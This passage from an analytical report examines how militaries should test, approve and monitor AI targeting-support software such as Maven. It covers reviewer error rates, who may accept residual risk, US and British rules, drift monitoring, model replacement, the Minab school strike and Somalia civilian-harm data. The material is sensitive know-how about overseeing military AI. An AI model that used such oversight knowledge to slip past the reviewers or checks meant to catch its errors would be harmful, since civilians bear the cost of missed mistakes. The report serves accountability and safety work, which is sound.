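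| Database labels are current | 10% of audited labels were out of date | The audit covered only 200 recommendations | A recent image and a source independent of the database |
| Summaries keep critical dates | Missing from 2% of test summaries and 6% of everyday ones | Nobody knows why the rates differ | The screen shows dates taken directly from the records |
| Reviewers catch errors | They accept 20% of wrong recommendations at 83 an hour and 45% at 500 | Each trial lasted one shift | A limit on pace |
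| Decoys do not get through | 12 of 40 did | The enemy may use other methods | No mobile launchers |

The evidence also has to support the number in the claim. If 50 recommendations a day are wrong and a tenth of those concern protected sites, five such sites reach the reviewers daily. One a day gets past them, or about 30 a month. The lawyer reads the same label and would stop few of them, so the check against an independent source has to catch 29 of the 30. If it caught 58 of 60 planted errors in a trial, the best estimate would be one protected site a month on the list, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as three or four. The claim would not yet be established, and the decision-maker would need a larger trial of the independent check.

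An assurance case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the case had missed key dangers and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A headquarters can reduce this risk by assigning a second assessor to look for reasons the case's argument is wrong.

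### Why one score is not enough

Senior officers often want a single rating, such as "medium risk", which is quick to read but can hide a contradiction between two pieces of evidence. Suppose the cell's reviewers caught 80% of wrong recommendations in an exercise, where they opened a recent image every time. In ordinary work, according to the logs, they open one for only 40% of recommendations. If they catch 10% of errors when they don't open an image, their everyday catch rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%, or 38%.

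The exercise result implies that ten errors a day get past the reviewers, while the logs imply 31. Their average, about 20, describes neither the exercise nor ordinary work. Combining the results into a rating would have hidden the disagreement, which is the most useful finding in the folder because it gives a reason to find out why people skip the image.

A score also doesn't show how well a risk was measured. Two systems might both be rated "medium", one after 3,000 trials and the other on the judgment of three experts. A decision-maker might reasonably approve the first and ask for more tests of the second.

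### Who may accept the remaining risk

Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but only a more senior acquisition official can accept a serious one, and only the head of acquisition for the service or agency can accept a high one. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but the standard gives no such role to people who live near the targets.

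The commander of the headquarters best understands the consequences of a delay, but also has the strongest reason to want more targets. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to avoid delaying the target lists. The supplier should have no say in accepting the risk, because it profits if the risk is accepted. The assessor shouldn't decide either, since someone who has to defend a decision may become less willing to report evidence against it.

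An officer above the cell's commander, with no target quota to meet, should probably approve the system and its conditions. The commander could tighten those conditions at any time. To loosen them in an emergency, the commander would have to record the reason and an end time and inform the approving officer. The agency that maintains the database should also sign the approval, because nobody in the cell can correct the database's labels. The approval should expire after a few months, so that continuing to use the system requires a new decision.

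Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose a rule making one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would prevent the reviewer and the lawyer from each assuming that the other had checked. But it would be unfair if the named person had 24 seconds per target and no power to slow the pace.

### The choices and what they cost

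The decision-maker has more options than yes and no:

| Decision | What speaks for it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve as proposed | The force gets the full benefit at once | None, unless an accident forces a halt |
| Limit by task | The software does only what the tests support | Staff handle launchers and snowy days by hand |
| Limit by pace | Reviewers and the lawyer have time to check | About 410 recommendations a day instead of 1,000 |
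| Require a second source | It can expose a wrong label | At most about 910 a day, plus the wait for images |
| Keep a manual fallback | The cell can still work if the system fails | Perhaps one day's assisted work a month, for practice |
| Refuse | Nobody depends on software that failed its tests | Perhaps 60 approved targets a day instead of 500 |

The lawyer limits the pace. A lawyer who needs three minutes per site can read 240 in a 12-hour shift. Reviewers pass 58% of the recommendations they see, so about 410 recommendations yield 240 sites. Two more lawyers would remove this limit and would probably cost less than a better model.

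Checking a second source adds less time than it may seem to, because only recommendations that pass review need it. If the review and the check take ten minutes each, the average time per recommendation rises from ten minutes to 15.8. The cell's 14,400 minutes of daily review time are then enough for 911 recommendations, with no slack for rushes. If the target can move, the wait for a new image could matter more than the added review time.

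Refusing to use the system makes sense if the tests reveal a dangerous fault that no condition can contain, but it wouldn't remove the old label, because staff working by hand would use the same database. On the evidence in the table above, the cell should get approval for fixed buildings only, with the second source, three lawyers and a practised fallback, once a larger trial confirms that the second source works.

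### The rules in late 2026

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous ones that engage targets a person has selected. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

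Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out decision support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves. They attribute the omission to a mistaken presumption that such systems preserve human judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the definition under discussion at a United Nations conference in November would also exclude Maven, because the definition covers only single systems that both select and strike a target. A bill before the U.S. Congress likewise defines an autonomous weapon as one that can do both without further intervention by an operator.

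The law of war and targeting doctrine still apply to every strike, including those proposed by decision-support software, but the directive does not require a senior official to review such software before a headquarters relies on it. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May 2026, would fill much of this gap. It would extend the policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, and would require testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation. The same text would create a framework for deploying AI models quickly, which could easily conflict with these requirements.

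#### Section 1533

Congress has already required assessments of military AI through section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text. The section gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2026 to set up a team drawn from across the department, and gives that team until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard assessment framework. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security requirements and time periods for validating models. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

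A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports the department's operations or other functions, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven meets the first test, with more than 100,000 users. A tool used only by the imagined cell would have too few users to count as major, even if it nominated every target in a war.

The law also concentrates on models. It requires the team to match the level of assessment to the risk of the use, which could lead the team to examine reviewers and workload, but the required contents include neither. The section also doesn't specify what happens to a system that does badly. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team. Harper reports that the current officer, Cameron Stanley, has described the results of Maven and similar work as "magic on the battlefield". He may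 still run a fair assessment despite his enthusiasm, but a leader from outside the office that promotes the software would be more convincing.

Other parts of the act apply to the agencies that supply the data. According to Lawfare, each part of the intelligence community must track how effective, safe and lawful its AI systems are, and the community must set risk-based testing standards for common uses.

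The timetable is the main weakness. Harper reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. That status, which gives a system a lasting place in budgets and plans, was due 15 months before the deadline for the assessments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend funding more tests in the meantime.

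#### Test guidance and the British approach

The Pentagon's test guidance is closer to what the cell needs. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions. A February 2025 guidebook covers testing during development. Carrying out this guidance requires staff, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing cut to 46 people.

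Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, so it covers decision support whether or not the software counts as a weapon. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval. The directive's broad scope makes it a better starting point than a rule that depends on whether the software can fire. But that scope doesn't ensure a demanding test, and a British assessor would still have to work out how many recommendations an hour a team can check.

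### Stricter rules or faster adoption

Crootof bases much of the case for stricter rules on incentives. The government shields military contractors from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of a defect. Accidents in war also rarely lead to legal action, because war crimes require wilful conduct. If neither the supplier nor the commander is held liable for a mistake, rules have to give them a reason to prevent it. She adds that precautions need not weaken a force, citing research in which special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence might explain both changes, but the finding counts against the idea that every precaution makes victory less likely.

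The military argument against delay is that it can also get people killed. A launcher that escapes during a review may fire on friendly troops, and a force that spends two years approving software may face an enemy that approved its own faster. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who argued that a system able to shorten the process leading to a strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Maven's rapid spread this year suggests that many headquarters also value speed.

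This argument combines two kinds of delay. Months of testing before adoption may do harm if war is close, but a headquarters can shorten them by approving a few well-tested tasks first. Minutes of checking before a strike matter greatly for a launcher, which can move, but hardly at all for a building that has stood for decades. The school at Minab was on a target list for the first day of a campaign whose start date the United States chose. According to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor, the pace settled after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day, less than half the first day's total. Strict checks on fixed sites would therefore do little harm, and the case for speed justifies lighter rules only for targets that move.

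### Watching the system in use

Approval is based on tests of past conditions, so the cell has to check whether the assumptions behind it still hold. For every recommendation, the log should record the software version, the date of each piece of evidence, what the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and the decision with its reason. It should also include any later corrections by the reviewers and the lawyer. Without the version number, an investigator could not tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

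The cell can easily count overrides, the cases in which people reject the software's advice, but a change in the override rate is hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 40% to 10%, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Bad weather or a frightening news story might raise it. To distinguish these causes, the cell needs an independent check, such as having other analysts use fresh sources to examine a random sample of 200 recommendations each week. At ten minutes each, this takes 33 hours a week, about 2% of the cell's review time.

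The sample can also reveal drift, a gradual change in conditions or performance. If 5% of recommendations are normally wrong, a weekly sample of 200 should contain about ten errors. The cell might investigate whenever it finds 20 or more, which would happen by chance less than once in five years at the normal error rate. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, each weekly sample would have about an even chance of reaching that threshold. If the rate rose only to 7%, reaching it would probably take months. The cell can catch smaller changes by adding up results over several weeks and by tracking the inputs, such as the share of images with snow.

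A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm, such as a school that the lawyer removes from the list. Near misses happen more often than disasters and kill nobody, so they are the least harmful way to learn. People report them only if they don't expect punishment, so a rise in reports may mean that staff have become more open. The House text would also create a Pentagon-wide programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

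Errors that nobody in the headquarters notices can come to light only from outside, through survivors, journalists or local officials. If their reports never reach a cell, its statistics will omit its worst mistakes and make its performance look better than it is. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) shows how poorly this channel can work. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties after the US attack on Venezuela in January, it learned that Southern Command, which oversees operations there, had no way to receive it. The Pentagon directed the group to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had lost most of its staff.

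### When the model changes overnight

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a headquarters can lose a model for reasons unrelated to how well it performs there. In Crootof's interpretation, Anthropic warned that its product was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Summarising for a targeting cell is a different task, so the warning is weak evidence about the quality of those summaries, but the change of supplier still affected them.

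How much re-testing such a change requires depends on what the model did. Defense One (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helped coordinate Maven's other modules and did not directly recommend targets. It also notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment functions are older than any language model. The Decoder, however, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. Defense One's account fits Maven's history better, but a model that only coordinates other modules can still cause errors if it queries the wrong database or passes on only part of the answer.

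If the imagined cell replaced its language model, the tests of the image recogniser and the audit of labels would still be valid. The assessor would have to repeat the tests of summaries, agreement with the user, chains of steps and how reviewers rely on the text. The assessor would also have to compare the individual failures, because two models with the same error rate can fail on different cases. Suppose the old model dropped a critical date from six of 300 test summaries, and the new one also drops six, but only one case is on both lists. The new model then fails on five cases that the old one handled correctly, and reviewers have had no reason to watch for those failures.

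To make this comparison after a sudden break, the headquarters must own the test cases and keep the old model's answers, since it may no longer be able to run that model. Checking 300 summaries at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, or one long shift for four or five people. Until the check is finished, reviewers can read the original reports. If that doubled a review to 20 minutes, the cell could handle 720 recommendations a day, a slowdown that is tolerable for a few days.

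Keeping a second, tested model ready would shorten the gap, though the cell would have to re-test both after every update. A headquarters that needs to adapt a replacement to its own files may also have to wait for secure computing capacity. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the conference Harper covered that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data.

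### Maven after Minab

The school strike led to another kind of change, meant to fix a known weakness. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added open-source information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

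These changes address the right problem and might well have caught the Minab error, since the school had an online presence. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so even if an analyst removes a target, the old label stays in the record for the next command or program that reads it.

The new alerts also add to the reviewers' workload, so commanders working at wartime pace might again have a reason to bypass the review. Any outdated label the software misses could look safer than before, because reviewers may take the lack of an alert as clearance.

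The system also needs people who can judge its alerts. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. Software can direct a skilled analyst to the right building, but replacing the analysts who left will take years.

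### What happened in Somalia

Monitoring should eventually show whether a system leads to more or less harm. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question for an early version of Maven in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation that The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Katrina Manson reported that Maven's image recognition reached a base used by American special forces in Somalia in December 2017. The investigation compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

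Bot Mutiny reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported killed or injured in about one in seven strikes before Maven and in more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 deaths per strike, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

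Much else changed around the time Maven arrived, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of those changes to Maven. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. American strikes surged that spring, months before Maven arrived. These policy changes could explain the whole increase, although Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, as its designers intended.

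The counts are uncertain. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The two periods in the study add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, more than the lower figure for the whole campaign. The study therefore probably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records. Official figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of strikes, although it was internally tracking reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

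Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is well supported. The study cannot show that Maven increased harm, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. The study also concerns software that is now nearly nine years old.

One case in the investigation shows why monitoring accuracy alone is not enough. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. A log of detections would record this one as a success because there was a vehicle.

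A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules of engagement. The Pentagon has the records to do this, but it rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.
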